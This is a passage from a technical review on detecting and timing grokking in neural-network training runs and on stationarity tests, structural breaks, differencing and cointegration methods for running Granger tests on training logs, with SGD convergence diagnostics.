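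In a pool of 22 runs, scoring each run by the metric's highest value gave an AUROC of 0.98 for the total weight norm and 0.41 for the residual. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the runs that did not grok tended to have higher peaks. The residual's 0.93 came from a different scoring method, so it does not contradict the 0.41. The pool mixed several weight-decay settings, and weight decay affects both the weight norm and whether a network groks within 6,000 steps. A metric could therefore separate the runs well because it reflects the weight-decay setting, without detecting that a jump is near.

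The 6,000-step limit also affects the labels. Some networks without weight decay generalized only after more than 500,000 steps, so a few of the runs labeled non-grokking might have grokked eventually. An alarm in one of those runs would not be false, but it would come too early to have much practical use.

### Effective rank after the jump

Truong measured the lag between grokking and the later settling of the embedding's effective rank. The embedding is the matrix that turns each input number into a vector. The lags below count the rank as settled once it has completed 90 percent of its fall after grokking. Truong calculates effective rank from squared singular values, which gives lower numbers than the definition used so far. For singular values of 3 and 1, Truong's definition gives 1.38 instead of 1.75.

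In multilayer perceptrons trained on arithmetic modulo 59, with six seeds per setting, the median gap between the clocks was 18,000 steps for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, about as long as grokking had taken. In the addition networks that grokked fastest, effective rank was about 50 at grokking and about 7 at the end of training. Measuring rank only at grokking would make these networks' solutions seem far more complicated than the ones they settled on.

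The rank's final value can also be misleading. In some runs with low weight decay, the rank stayed near 22 after grokking and then collapsed to about 4 much later, while the weight norm roughly doubled. Truong's audit therefore checks that the rank has levelled off before using its final value. It also flags runs that ended too soon and excludes settings where the network never fully generalized.

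The audit corrected one of Truong's own results. Truong held the weight norm at different multiples of a reference value and checked whether it determined when compression finished. With five settings for addition, the rank correlation between norm and compression time was 0.95, which suggested that the same process controlled the timing of both compression and grokking. With nine settings, the correlation fell to 0.29, although the norm still predicted well when grokking occurred.

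How much of the fall in rank comes before grokking depends on the architecture. Truong measures it as

$$f = \frac{r_{\text{start}} - r_{\text{grok}}}{r_{\text{start}} - r_{\text{final}}},$$

where $r$ is the effective rank at the start of training, at grokking and at the end. The share was 0.87 in a transformer without normalization layers and 0.25 after adding LayerNorm, a common normalization layer, and changing nothing else. In a multilayer perceptron it was 0.66. So the halfway point of the fall comes before grokking in the plain transformer and after it in the transformer with LayerNorm. The same metric, measured in the same way, can lead in one network and lag in another.

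This comparison used few seeds and runs of at most 60,000 steps, and Truong trusts the direction of the change more than its size. The reason for the change is still unclear. LayerNorm makes a network insensitive to the scale of its inputs. To see whether this explains the change, Truong tested a simpler layer that does the same for the embedding alone. The share stayed at 0.90, which counts against that explanation.

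### Metrics that disagree about the order

Other metrics also differ in whether they change before or after grokking. Truong cites a study by Sivasankar in which a measure of how well the network's Fourier components are synchronized reached its final level 500 to 3,000 steps before grokking (1,700 on average). Truong also cites work by Tang and colleagues in which test accuracy rose about 1,000 steps before a change in the topology of the embedding, which tracks whether its points form loops.

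Whether a metric changes before or after grokking can also depend on the task. Xu measured the share of the weights' total movement that lies along a single direction. In one Dyck run this share peaked at step 600 and then fell, while on SCAN it was still rising after grokking. The size of the Dyck lead depends on how grokking is defined. It is 2,300 steps if grokking means sustained 98 percent accuracy, but zero if it means first reaching 95 percent, which that run also did at step 600.

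The gap between the two largest singular values of an attention matrix also grows at different times on different tasks. In an addition run from Xu's first paper, it had opened by step 2,800, before grokking at step 3,100. On Dyck and SCAN, it was still small at grokking and kept growing for thousands of steps. Xu's second paper therefore treats the gap as a consequence of continued weight decay rather than a precondition for generalizing.

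| Metric | Event | Timing relative to grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier synchronization | Reaches its final level | 500 to 3,000 steps before |
| Commutator defect, modular arithmetic | Passes ten times its baseline | 600 to 1,600 steps before |
| Linear-model residual | Raises an alarm | Before, in 4 of 5 runs |
| Linear-model residual | Peaks | About 1,000 steps after |
| Topology of the embedding | Changes | About 1,000 steps after |
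| Effective rank of the embedding, perceptrons | Settles near its final level | 17,000 to 18,000 steps after |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of event, as in the logistic example. The residual appears twice in the table because it rises before grokking and peaks after it. In Wang and colleagues' runs with a weight decay of 1, grokking occurred at step 3,387 on average and the residual peaked at step 4,374 on average.

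The choice of event doesn't explain all the differences in timing, since Fourier synchronization and effective rank have different dates even though both are dated by when they reach their final level. The two metrics may well describe different parts of what the network is learning. But the measurements come from different networks, tasks and definitions of grokking, so the gaps in the table can't be combined into one timeline. Truong makes the same point about rank and topology, and suggests measuring both in the same runs.

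### What a lead is worth without runs that never grok

A lead exists only for runs that grok. If every run in a study does so, even an alarm that goes off in all networks will have a perfect record. Its value as a warning depends on how often it goes off in other runs:

$$\text{odds of grokking after an alarm} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{true-positive rate}}{\text{false-positive rate}}.$$

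In Wang and colleagues' test set, the odds that a run would grok were 5 to 12 before an alarm, or a 29 percent chance. An alarm from their chosen rule multiplies those odds by 0.80/0.50, or 1.6, which raises the chance to 40 percent. The most sensitive rule has a longer median lead, but its alarm multiplies the odds by only 1.09, so it is almost useless for predicting grokking.

In modular arithmetic, the commutator defect flagged all 12 runs that grokked. Xu also ran three seeds for each of two operations that never grokked. Their defect growth of 30 to 50 times the baseline is well past the relative threshold, but the rule also requires a defect above 20. If all six runs met both conditions, the false-positive rate is also 100%, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and an alarm doesn't change the odds of grokking. Mehendale and Chopra's Fourier detector had the same weakness, since it also went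 off in networks trained on random labels.

A handful of control runs is too few to show that a metric's false-positive rate is low. Even with no false alarms in six runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for that rate extends to 46 percent. If the controls differ from the grokking runs in weight decay or task, the metric can easily differ between the groups for reasons unrelated to the timing of grokking. The best controls differ from the grokking runs only in the seed and fail to grok, but such runs may be rare.

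Among Xu's three Dyck runs at a learning rate of 0.0001, those with earlier alarm onsets grokked later. The onsets were at steps 1,000, 9,000 and 13,500, and the runs grokked at steps 44,000, 32,000 and 29,000, respectively. An alarm that cannot predict whether a network will grok might still help predict when, if earlier onsets went with earlier grokking among runs with the same settings. Three runs are too few to establish a reversed relationship, but they do not support using the onset as a forecast.

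## Checking a log for stationarity before testing

A plot or the run's settings will show many of the changes that distort a Granger test, so both are worth checking before any formal test. Each column of the log needs its own check. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) points out that a network's weights may never settle even though some quantities computed from the trained network settle into a stable distribution.

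### Plots, marks and segments

The first check is to plot each unsmoothed metric against the optimizer step, with the learning rate on the same horizontal axis. The plot should mark the events known in advance: the end of warmup, the start of decay, and any change of data mix or batch size. Events found only in the log, such as loss spikes and the grokking onset, should be in a different colour, because a break test needs a stricter cutoff if the break date was chosen from the data.

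The marks divide the log into segments. The analyst drops the first rows of each segment, because a series takes time to adjust after a change, especially at a low learning rate. The analyst then calculates the mean, the variance and the first autocorrelation (the correlation between each value and the one before it) from the remaining rows, using each segment's own mean.

Two segments of a series will differ somewhat by chance even if the series is stationary. The table gives approximate limits on the difference between two separate 100-row segments of the same stationary series. Chance alone pushes the difference past each limit about 5 percent of the time.

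| Comparison | Independent rows | Rows that carry over 0.9 of the last value |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, in standard deviations | 0.28 | 1.15 |
| Larger variance divided by smaller | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Difference in first autocorrelation | 0.28 | 0.12 |

A persistent series wanders, so its mean and variance can differ a lot between segments even when the process hasn't changed. Its autocorrelation is easier to estimate. Comparing autocorrelation between segments would readily detect the rise from 0.35 to 0.90 calculated earlier for a learning-rate cut.

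### The augmented Dickey-Fuller and KPSS tests

The augmented Dickey-Fuller (ADF) test fits the regression

$$\Delta y_t = \alpha + \delta t + \gamma y_{t-1} + \sum_{j=1}^{p} c_j\,\Delta y_{t-j} + e_t,$$

where $\Delta y_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$. The null hypothesis is a unit root, $\gamma = 0$. If $\gamma$ is negative, the series tends to return to its mean or trend. The lagged changes absorb any remaining autocorrelation, and an information criterion usually sets their number, $p$. The test statistic is the t statistic of $\gamma$, but it doesn't follow the usual t distribution under the null hypothesis. With 200 rows, the 5 percent cutoff is about −2.88 with an intercept and −3.43 with an intercept and a trend.

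The KPSS test, named after the initials of its four authors, takes stationarity as the null hypothesis. It subtracts the mean (or a fitted trend) from the series and adds up the residuals to get running totals $S_t$. The statistic is

$$\text{KPSS} = \frac{1}{T^2\hat\omega^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T} S_t^2,$$

where $\hat\omega^2$ estimates the long-run variance, which is the variance plus twice the sum of the autocovariances. If the series is stationary, the totals stay fairly small. The 5 percent cutoff is 0.463 around a mean and 0.146 around a trend.

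Because the null hypotheses are opposite, it is useful to run both tests.

| ADF | KPSS | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects a unit root | Does not reject stationarity | The mean is stable, though noise and coefficients may not be |
| Does not reject | Rejects | A unit root or a large break |
| Rejects | Rejects | A break, an unmodelled trend, or strong persistence that fades |
| Does not reject | Does not reject | Too little data to tell |

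Strong persistence can make the KPSS test wrongly reject stationarity because the long-run variance is hard to estimate. For a stationary series of 200 rows with a carry-over of 0.9, an estimate that uses only four autocovariances is far too small, so the statistic averages roughly 0.6, which is above the cutoff.

The choice of lags can also change the test result. One metric from the earlier shared-shift example has unit noise around a level that moves from −1 to +1 halfway through 200 rows. Its ADF statistic is about −8.2 without lagged changes, so the test firmly rejects a unit root. With four lagged changes, the statistic is about −2.5, and the test usually doesn't reject. The KPSS statistic is about 2.9 with four autocovariances, so that test rejects stationarity. A researcher who ran only the first ADF test would have called the metric stationary and then found false feedback.

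### Breaks that look like unit roots

Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that even in very large samples, standard tests cannot reject a unit root when a series fluctuates around a trend with a single break. Perron tested 14 American economic series and, after allowing for a drop in level at the crash of 1929, rejected a unit root in 11 of them.

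A jump in a metric has a similar effect. If the shift in the example above were ten times the noise instead of twice, the ADF statistic would be about −2.2 even without lagged changes, because the two levels would be so far apart that each value would predict the next very well, as in a random walk. Adding a dummy variable that switches at the break brings the statistic to about −14.

The test doesn't always fail this way, however. When the slope changes, the result also depends on when it changes. Suppose the regression includes an intercept and a trend. If the slope changes late, as in the final decay of a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the series moves away from the fitted trend at the end, which looks like a unit root. If it changes early, as when a loss falls quickly and then slowly, the series starts far from the trend and returns to it, which looks stationary. Ventosa-Santaulària and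 Vera-Valdés also find that it matters which half of the sample contains the change, but they reverse the two cases, apparently by mistake. They also show that if the regression has neither an intercept nor a trend, the statistic for a series with a broken trend is always positive in large samples, so the test never rejects a unit root.

Perron treated the break dates as known. Zivot and Andrews (1992), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil-Price Shock*, offered a test for an unknown date. For a shift in level, it fits

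$$\Delta y_t = \alpha + \delta t + \theta\,DU_t + \gamma y_{t-1} + \sum_{j=1}^{p} c_j\,\Delta y_{t-j} + e_t$$

for every possible break date, with $DU_t$ switching from 0 to 1 after it, and keeps the date that gives the most negative t statistic for $\gamma$. Searching over dates gives chance more opportunities, so the 5 percent cutoff is −4.80, compared with about −3.8 for a known date in the middle of the log. Zivot and Andrews objected that Perron had picked the crash and the oil shock with the data in view. That objection doesn't apply to a learning-rate cut written into the schedule, but it does apply to grokking. Their null hypothesis is a unit root without any break, so a rejection could also come from a random walk that jumps.

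A log may have several breaks. *Testing for unit roots and granger non-causality in time series*, which studies stock indices, notes that multiple breaks cause problems for both unit-root tests and Granger tests. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard method for finding several breaks at unknown dates. It divides the sample into segments, fits a separate regression to each, and chooses the break dates that minimize the total squared error. Researchers then use further tests or an information criterion to decide how many breaks to keep. They often require each segment to cover at least 15 percent of the sample, which is 12 rows in a log of 80.

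The Bai-Perron method can find false breaks in a training log. It tends to find several shifts in the mean of a random walk, because the series spends long periods at different levels. It may also divide a gradual rise in accuracy into steps. An estimated break date is more credible if it falls next to a marked event or also appears in other runs with the same schedule.

### What tests on one column miss

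The ADF and KPSS tests check for changes in the mean and for shocks that never fade, so the earlier noise series, whose variance drops a hundredfold, will usually pass both. Comparing variances between segments reveals the drop, as does plotting the squared residuals of the VAR.

Changes in how two metrics are related can be invisible in either column. In the earlier example of a link whose sign reverses halfway through the log, both X and Y are white noise with constant variance, so no stationarity test on one column can detect the reversal. The Chow test can, because it compares one regression for the whole log with separate regressions for each half. With 200 rows, the pooled regression leaves a squared error of about 250 and the separate ones about 200 in total. Each regression has three coefficients (an intercept and one lag of each metric), so

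$$F = \frac{(250-200)/3}{200/194} \approx 16,$$

far above the 5 percent cutoff of about 2.7. This version of the test assumes a known break date and equal noise in both halves. The Bai-Perron method can search for the date if it's applied to the same regression instead of to the mean of one column.

All of these tests have little power with about 50 rows. For a stationary series with a carry-over of 0.9, the true $\gamma$ is −0.1 and the standard error of its estimate is roughly 0.06. The true value is therefore only about 1.6 standard errors below zero, but the test rejects a unit root only when the estimate is about 2.9 standard errors below. Failing to reject a unit root in such a short log is very weak evidence that the series is nonstationary.

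A longer run in the same regime helps, but logging rows more often barely does. With ten times as many rows over the same steps, the carry-over from row to row rises to about 0.99, and the true $\gamma$ is still 1.6 standard errors below zero.

### Diagnostics from stochastic optimization

In a related problem, optimization researchers want to know when SGD at a constant learning rate has stopped making progress, so that they can lower the rate. If the whole training process is stationary, every metric that depends only on its current state is also stationary, and the relationships between those metrics are stable. However, each of their diagnostics checks only one consequence of stationarity.

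The oldest diagnostic, which Georg Pflug proposed in 1983, averages the inner product of successive gradients. While the network is still travelling towards a minimum, successive gradients point in similar directions and the product tends to be positive. Near the minimum, the next gradient pulls back a step that followed the noise in the previous one, and the average becomes slightly negative. *Convergence diagnostics for stochastic gradient descent with constant learning rate* (Chee and Toulis, 2017) uses this in a procedure that declares convergence when the running sum becomes negative after an initial waiting period. The paper also notes that if the learning rate is so high that SGD overshoots and diverges, successive gradients point in opposite directions and the procedure declares convergence almost at once. A negative sum could also be misleading near the edge of stability, where the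 parameters oscillate in the sharpest direction.

A more basic problem is noise. In the one-parameter model, the stationary average of the product is

$$E[g_t\,g_{t+1}] = -\frac{rh\,s^2}{2-rh}.$$

With $h = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the expected product is about $-0.053\,s^2$, while a single product has a standard deviation of about $1.05\,s^2$. The average therefore takes about 1,600 steps to be two standard errors below zero, or about 160,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. The effect of the starting point fades to a tenth of its initial size much sooner, after 22 steps at the higher learning rate and 229 at the lower.

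Pesme, Dieuleveut and Flammarion (2020), in *On Convergence-Diagnostic based Step Sizes for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved the general version for quadratic losses. SGD reaches its stationary phase in a number of steps proportional to $1/r$, but the sign of Pflug's average is unreliable until the number of steps exceeds the order of $1/r^2$. Before then, for small learning rates, the sign is about equally likely to be positive or negative. In their least-squares experiment with a million steps, the test cut the learning rate so early and so often that the loss hardly improved afterwards.

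Yaida (2018), in *Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent*, found a relation that holds exactly in any stationary state of SGD, without assuming a quadratic loss. For parameters $\theta$ and batch gradient $g$, one update gives

$$\lVert\theta_{t+1}\rVert^2 = \lVert\theta_t\rVert^2 - 2r\,\theta_t\cdot g_t + r^2\lVert g_t\rVert^2.$$

In a stationary state the average squared norm doesn't change, so

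$$E[\theta\cdot g] = \frac{r}{2}\,E\lVert g\rVert^2.$$

Yaida averages both sides over the second half of the steps since the learning rate last changed, and lowers the rate when the two averages agree to within 1 percent. In tests on two small image classifiers, this schedule reached accuracy comparable to that of a preset schedule.

For SGD without momentum, the rule can be applied to an ordinary log. Adding up the first equation over $N$ steps shows that agreement within 1 percent means

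$$\bigl|\lVert\theta_N\rVert^2 - \lVert\theta_0\rVert^2\bigr| < 0.01\,r^2\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\lVert g_t\rVert^2.$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, 10,000 steps and an average squared gradient norm of 1, the rule allows the squared weight norm to change by at most 1. The gradient must be the one the optimizer used, including any weight-decay term. The rule checks only whether the weight norm has levelled off. Yaida warns that the relation is necessary for stationarity but not sufficient, and that a stationary state may not exist. Without weight decay, for example, a classifier's weights can grow indefinitely. The relation has a version for momentum, but AdamW's rescaled steps need a different one.

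Yaida's rule also ignores chance variation in the averages. Lang, Zhang and Xiao (2019), in *Using Statistics to Automate Stochastic Optimization*, calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the two sides and require the whole interval to be close to zero. Since neighbouring steps are correlated, they divide the record into batches and estimate the uncertainty from the spread of the batch means. Their method matched hand-tuned schedules on two image tasks and one language task, but Pesme and colleagues argue that it lowers the learning rate too rarely. *Statistical Adaptive Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2020) instead takes stationarity as the null hypothesis, as the KPSS test does, so a noisy record is more likely to be judged stationary. The same paper gives a simpler test, which needs only a log, of whether the training loss is still sloping downward. However, it uses the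 ordinary t-test, which understates the uncertainty when the rows are autocorrelated.

Pesme and colleagues instead propose tracking the squared distance between the current weights and those at the last change of learning rate. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the slope of this distance is about 2 while SGD makes steady progress and 0 once it is stationary. A random walk would give a slope of 1. When they tried this on ResNet-18, an image classifier, test accuracy levelled off around epoch 50, but the distance kept growing until about epoch 150. Lowering the learning rate at epoch 50 gave worse final accuracy than waiting for the distance to level off. A flat accuracy curve is therefore weak evidence that the other logged quantities have become stationary.

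Li and Xie (2024), in *Coupling-based Convergence Diagnostic and Stepsize Scheme for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, train two copies of a model from different starting weights on identical batches. In the one-parameter model the noise cancels exactly and the gap between the copies shrinks by a factor of $1 - rh$ per step, so a small gap means that the starting weights no longer have much effect on the run. This avoids the noise that makes Pflug's test fail, but it requires a second run, and the proof assumes a loss with a single minimum. Two copies of a real network could settle in different places and stay far apart even if both were stationary.

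### From symptom to remedy

Several symptoms may appear in the same log, and a remedy for one can leave the others in place.

| Symptom | Likely problem | Remedy to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Steady slope in the mean | Trend | Add a trend term or subtract the trend |
| ADF does not reject, KPSS does, and no break is visible | Unit root | Differencing or extra lags |
| Level or slope changes at a scheduled event | Break at a known date | A dummy variable, or a separate test on each segment |
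| Level jumps at an unscheduled step | Break at an unknown date | A change-point or regime-switching model |
| One extreme row | Loss spike | A dummy for that row, with results reported both ways |
| Residuals much larger in one segment | Changing variance | Robust standard errors or separate segments |
| Chow test rejects equal coefficients | Changing links between metrics | Separate VARs for each regime |
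| Autocorrelation drifts during cosine decay | Gradually changing coefficients | A windowed or time-varying VAR |
| Metric flat except for one jump | Only one event to learn from | More seeds and placebo pairings |
| About 50 rows, and neither ADF nor KPSS rejects | Low power | A longer run or more seeds |

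## Differencing, detrending and extra lags

A common response to a failed stationarity check is to difference the series and run the Granger test on the changes. *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* (2025), a forecasting paper, applies an ADF test to the first 1,000 time steps, differences the series where necessary, and then runs the Granger tests.

Papana, Kyrtsou and colleagues describe a fuller rule from econometrics in *Identification of causal relationships in non-stationary time series with an information measure*. If every series is stationary, researchers fit the VAR to the original data. If not, they test for cointegration, then use an error-correction model if they find it or fit the VAR to the differenced data if they don't. The rule doesn't cover structural breaks, which are common in training logs.

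| Method | Removes | Leaves | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differencing | Unit roots and linear trends | Changes of slope, variance or coefficients; jumps, as pulses | Links between levels; series that were already stationary |
| Subtracting a fitted curve | Smooth trends | Unit roots and jumps | Slow links that are real |
| Schedule as a regressor | Changes tied to the schedule | Unit roots and unscheduled jumps | Power, through extra coefficients |
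| Extra untested lags | Distortion from unit roots | Breaks in Y, changing variance or coefficients | Power, mainly for slow links |

### Differencing a series that was already stationary

Differencing a random walk leaves only its independent shocks. Differencing white noise $w_t$ gives $w_t - w_{t-1}$, which has twice the variance and a first autocorrelation of −0.5, because each shock appears in two successive differences with opposite signs. If a stationary series carries over a fraction $\phi$ of its last value, the first autocorrelation after differencing is $-(1-\phi)/2, which is only −0.05 when $\phi$ is 0.9. Differencing therefore does the most damage to noisy metrics whose successive values are weakly correlated, such as a gradient norm logged every 200 steps.

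Over-differencing can also create a false link. Let Y be white noise with variance 1, and let X repeat Y one row late, so that $X_t = Y_{t-1}$. Before differencing, neither metric's past helps to predict Y. After differencing both, a regression of the change in Y on its own first lag has an error variance of 1.5. The lagged change in X equals the change in Y two rows back, and adding it lowers the error variance to 1.33. With 200 usable rows, F is about 25. X only supplies a second lag of the change in Y, which helps the prediction because of the differencing.

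Adding lags weakens this effect, and Giles (2011), in *Testing for Granger Causality*, says it usually removes the autocorrelation. No finite number of lags removes it completely, because an over-differenced series is not invertible, meaning that a researcher cannot recover its latest shock from a fading sum of past values. Chang and Dickey (1994), in *Recognizing Overdifferenced Time Series*, describe how to detect over-differencing from the inverse autocorrelations, which are the autocorrelations of a model with the autoregressive and moving-average parts exchanged. Florida State University's *Invertibility* explains that these should fade very slowly for an over-differenced series.

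### A jump becomes a pulse

Suppose two unrelated metrics, X and Y, are random walks with shocks of variance 1. Each also jumps once by 10, and Y jumps one row after X, perhaps because of smoothing or the logging interval. Differencing leaves 200 usable rows of white noise with a single pulse of size 10 in each series.

In the test from X to Y with one lag, the squares of $X_{t-1}$ add up to about 200 from the noise and 100 from the pulse, and so do the squares of $Y_t$. The products of $X_{t-1}$ and $Y_t$ average out to zero except in the row where the two pulses line up, which contributes $10 \times 10 = 100$. Y's own past adds nothing, so

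$$b_1 = \frac{100}{300} = \frac13, \qquad F = \frac{100^2/300}{(300 - 100^2/300)/197} \approx 24.6.$$

The 5 percent cutoff is 3.89. F averages about 1 in the other direction, so the test indicates a one-way link from X to Y, but that result comes from one row of data.

With heteroskedasticity-robust standard errors, which allow the noise variance to differ between rows, the t statistic of $b_1$ falls from 5.0 to about 1.5. The residual in the pulse row is $10 - 10/3 \approx 6.7$, and that row accounts for about 94 percent of the robust variance estimate. A stricter version, HC3, enlarges the residuals of rows with unusual predictor values and gives a t of about 1.0. Dropping the row, or adding a dummy variable for it, removes the result entirely.

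Smaller pulses can also cause a false rejection. Two pulses of size 6 give an F of about 4.7. With more lags in the model, the pulses can be further apart and still cause one. If Y's pulse of size 10 comes one to four rows after X's, a test with four lags gives an F of about 6.0, above the cutoff of 2.42. But pulses in the same row don't create a link, because the test uses only past values of X.

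Robust errors help much less when the jump takes several rows, as it usually does in grokking. Suppose both metrics rise during the same ten rows, each by 10 standard deviations of the differenced noise per row. With one lag, F is about 25 in both directions, and robust errors lower t only from about 5 to about 4.5. Deleting one row doesn't help either. A dummy for the whole rise would remove the link, but it would also remove the event that a study of grokking is meant to explain.

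### Cointegration and error correction

Even when every series has a unit root, differencing may discard a real link if the series are cointegrated. The gap between Y and some multiple $aX$ then keeps returning to its usual size. Engle and Granger (1987), in *Co-Integration and Error Correction*, describe such series with an error-correction model, in which the gap helps to predict the next changes:

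$$\Delta Y_t = -\alpha\,(Y_{t-1} - aX_{t-1}) + \text{lagged changes in } Y \text{ and } X + e_t.$$

A second equation of the same form describes $\Delta X_t$. The gap must affect at least one series, or they would drift apart. Cointegration therefore implies Granger causality in at least one direction. A VAR on the differences is misspecified because it omits the gap, which a VAR on the original series includes implicitly.

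The loss can be severe if the gap closes slowly. Suppose that the norm of one layer, X, follows a random walk, and the norm of another, Y, closes 2.5 percent of the gap between them at each row:

$$Y_t = Y_{t-1} - 0.025\,(Y_{t-1} - X_{t-1}) + \text{noise}.$$

All the shocks have variance 1. With 500 rows, a test that uses the gap detects the link about 90 percent of the time, compared with about 9 percent for a test on the differences, which is barely above that test's false positive rate. The differences test does poorly because the last change in X moves Y by only 0.025 times that change, and the useful information is in the accumulated gap.

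Engle and Granger estimate the model in two steps. The researcher first regresses Y on X to estimate $a$, then uses the residuals as the gap in the error-correction model. The first step is the same regression that produces spurious results for independent random walks, so the researcher must test for cointegration before the second. The test is a unit-root test on the residuals, with a stricter cutoff because least squares chooses the value of $a$ that makes the residuals look most stationary. Such tests often miss cointegration when the gap closes slowly. In Engle and Granger's simulations, the most powerful test found cointegration 66 percent of the time when the gap lost a fifth of its size at each time step, but only 20 percent when it lost a tenth.

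The null hypothesis of the final Granger test must set the coefficients on both the gap and the lagged changes in X to zero. Papana and colleagues treat the gap as the long-run effect and the lagged changes as the short-run effect. A researcher who tests only the short-run coefficients can miss a link like the one between the two norms. If a learning-rate cut changes the usual size of the gap, the model must also include a dummy variable for that shift.

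### Subtracting a fitted curve

Another remedy is to fit a smooth curve to each metric and test the residuals. The curve might be a straight line, a polynomial, or a power law that levels off, which often suits a loss. If the metric is a smooth trend plus stationary noise, this works well and avoids the negative autocorrelation that over-differencing causes. However, it doesn't remove a unit root. Ohanian's false results, for example, came from a linearly detrended VAR.

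Polynomials also fit jumps poorly. The table uses the earlier example of two unrelated metrics that shift level halfway through a log with 200 usable rows. It shows the F statistic for a test with one lag, excluding the contribution of chance. The values account for the row where the shift occurs.

| Treatment of both metrics | F, shift of 2 noise standard deviations | F, shift of 10 |
|---|---|---|
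| None | 24 | 46 |
| Subtract a straight line | 5 | 38 |
| Subtract a cubic polynomial | 2 | 31 |
| Dummy at the correct date | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting a cubic trend nearly removes the false link for the small shift but not for the large one. The fitted curve also starts to bend before the shift, so the residuals drift before it too. On a plot, this drift could look like an early warning.

Xu subtracted a fitted cubic from the update ratio and the validation loss before calculating their correlation at different lags. The training data and learning-rate schedule changed a third of the way through the 60 GPT-2 checkpoints. Subtracting a cubic from a level shift at that point leaves about 19 percent of the shift's variance. Two unrelated metrics that both jumped there by ten standard deviations of their noise would still have a correlation of about 0.8. When Xu calculated the ratio for the whole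 model from ten successive changes between checkpoints, its correlation with the loss peaked at 0.87 in absolute value, at a lag of one checkpoint. Some of that correlation may come from the part of the shift that the cubic didn't remove.

Xu also regressed the ratio on the validation loss, to remove the loss's influence, and tested whether the residual still predicted the loss. It did, with p = 0.018 for one lag. This adds little to the original test, which already includes the past loss. If the residual is $X_t - cY_t$, then $Y_{t-1}$ and $X_{t-1} - cY_{t-1}$ together carry the same information as $Y_{t-1}$ and $X_{t-1}$, so F doesn't change. Using earlier values of the loss to calculate the residual can change F somewhat, but it doesn't remove a break that both metrics share.

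### The schedule as a regressor

In a training run, unlike in most economic data, the experimenter knows when the settings changed and can add the logged learning rate and dummies for scheduled events to both regressions. These variables use no information from the future, because the schedule was fixed before the run.

Adding the learning rate on its own allows only the mean to change, but the schedule also changes the coefficients. In the one-parameter model, the update can be written as

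$$x_{t+1} = x_t - h\,(r_t x_t) - r_t\xi_t.$$

The coefficient on $x_t$ changes with the learning rate $r_t$, but the coefficient on the product $r_t x_t$ is always $-h$. Multiplying the lagged values by the learning rate therefore turns a model with changing coefficients into one with constant coefficients. For a log, the full regression becomes

$$Y_t = a_0 + c\,r_t + \theta D_t + \sum_{j=1}^{m}(a_j + p_j r_t)\,Y_{t-j} + \sum_{j=1}^{m}(b_j + q_j r_t)\,X_{t-j} + u_t,$$

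where $r_t$ is now the average learning rate between rows $t-1$ and $t$, and $D_t$ is a dummy for an event such as a change of data. The null hypothesis is that every $b_j$ and $q_j$ is zero. The restricted regression keeps all the other terms, including the products of the learning rate and Y's past.

Products with a dummy work the same way. In the earlier example, where the link reverses sign halfway through the log, adding $D_tX_{t-1}$ and jointly testing the coefficients on $X_{t-1}$ and $D_tX_{t-1}$ gives an F of about 24, so the test now detects the link.

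The noise variance still changes, since the noise term is $r_t\xi_t$. In the one-parameter model, dividing the whole equation by $r_t$ makes the variance constant:

$$\frac{x_{t+1} - x_t}{r_t} = -h\,x_t - \xi_t.$$

Real metrics needn't follow this formula, so robust standard errors or weights estimated from the residuals are safer.

The linear product is also only approximate when many steps separate the rows. With rows ten steps apart and $h = 1$, the carry-over is 0.35 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.90 at 0.01. A straight line between these points gives 0.66 at a rate of 0.05, but the true value is 0.60. The error is larger when the logs are sparser or the learning rates cover a wider range. Coefficients that vary for other reasons, such as rising curvature, need a more flexible model.

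With two lags, one event and a varying learning rate, these terms increase the number of coefficients in the regression from 5 to 11, which is a lot for 50 rows. Some of the coefficients may also be impossible to estimate separately. If the learning rate changes only once, its column and the event dummy contain the same information, so one of them must be dropped. Under a cosine schedule, the learning rate is a smooth curve that can absorb any slow drift, whatever its cause.

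Some training programs lower the learning rate when the validation loss stops improving. The schedule then depends on one of the metrics in the test, so it can no longer be assumed to be fixed in advance. Including the schedule can also hide a real influence that passes through the learning rate.

### Extra lags that stay out of the test

Toda and Yamamoto (1995), in *Statistical inference in vector autoregressions with possibly integrated processes*, showed how to run a valid test without differencing or deciding whether the series are cointegrated. Giles sets out the procedure in detail, and its main steps are:

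1. Use the ADF and KPSS tests to find $d$, the largest number of times that any of the series needs differencing to become stationary. For a random walk, $d = 1$.
2. Fit a VAR to the original, undifferenced series. Choose the lag order $m$ with an information criterion, and increase it if the residuals are autocorrelated.
3. Refit the VAR with $m + d$ lags.
4. In the equation for Y, use a Wald test to check whether the first $m$ coefficients of X are all zero. Leave the last $d$ out of the test.
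5. Compare the statistic with a chi-squared distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom.

The method requires $d$ to be no larger than the true lag order. Giles applied it to monthly prices of two kinds of coffee. The information criteria suggested three lags, but the residuals were autocorrelated until Giles used six. With $d = 1$, the final model had seven lags, and the test covered only the first six. Built-in Granger commands often test every lag in the model, which would undo the correction, so Giles entered the seventh lag as an exogenous variable.

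To see why the extra lag works, take an example from Hecq, Margaritella and Smeekes (2023), in *Inference in Non-stationary High-Dimensional VARs*. Let $Y_t = \beta X_{t-1} + u_t$ and $X_t = \rho X_{t-1} + v_t$, where $\rho$ may or may not be 1. Substituting for $X_{t-1}$ gives

$$Y_t = \beta v_{t-1} + \beta\rho X_{t-2} + u_t.$$

With $X_{t-2}$ in the regression, the coefficient on $X_{t-1}$ measures the effect of the shock $v_{t-1}$. That shock is stationary even if X is a random walk, so the estimate of $\beta$ follows the usual normal distribution in large samples. The researcher doesn't need to know $\rho$, which helps when a low learning rate puts a metric close to a unit root.

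Hecq and colleagues prove that only X needs the extra lags. They also point out that unnecessary lags reduce power slightly but don't over-difference the data. They recommend $d = 2$ when a series may be close to a unit root. This makes mistakes in the first step less harmful. Such mistakes are likely, since unit-root tests that look identical can give different results in different R packages.

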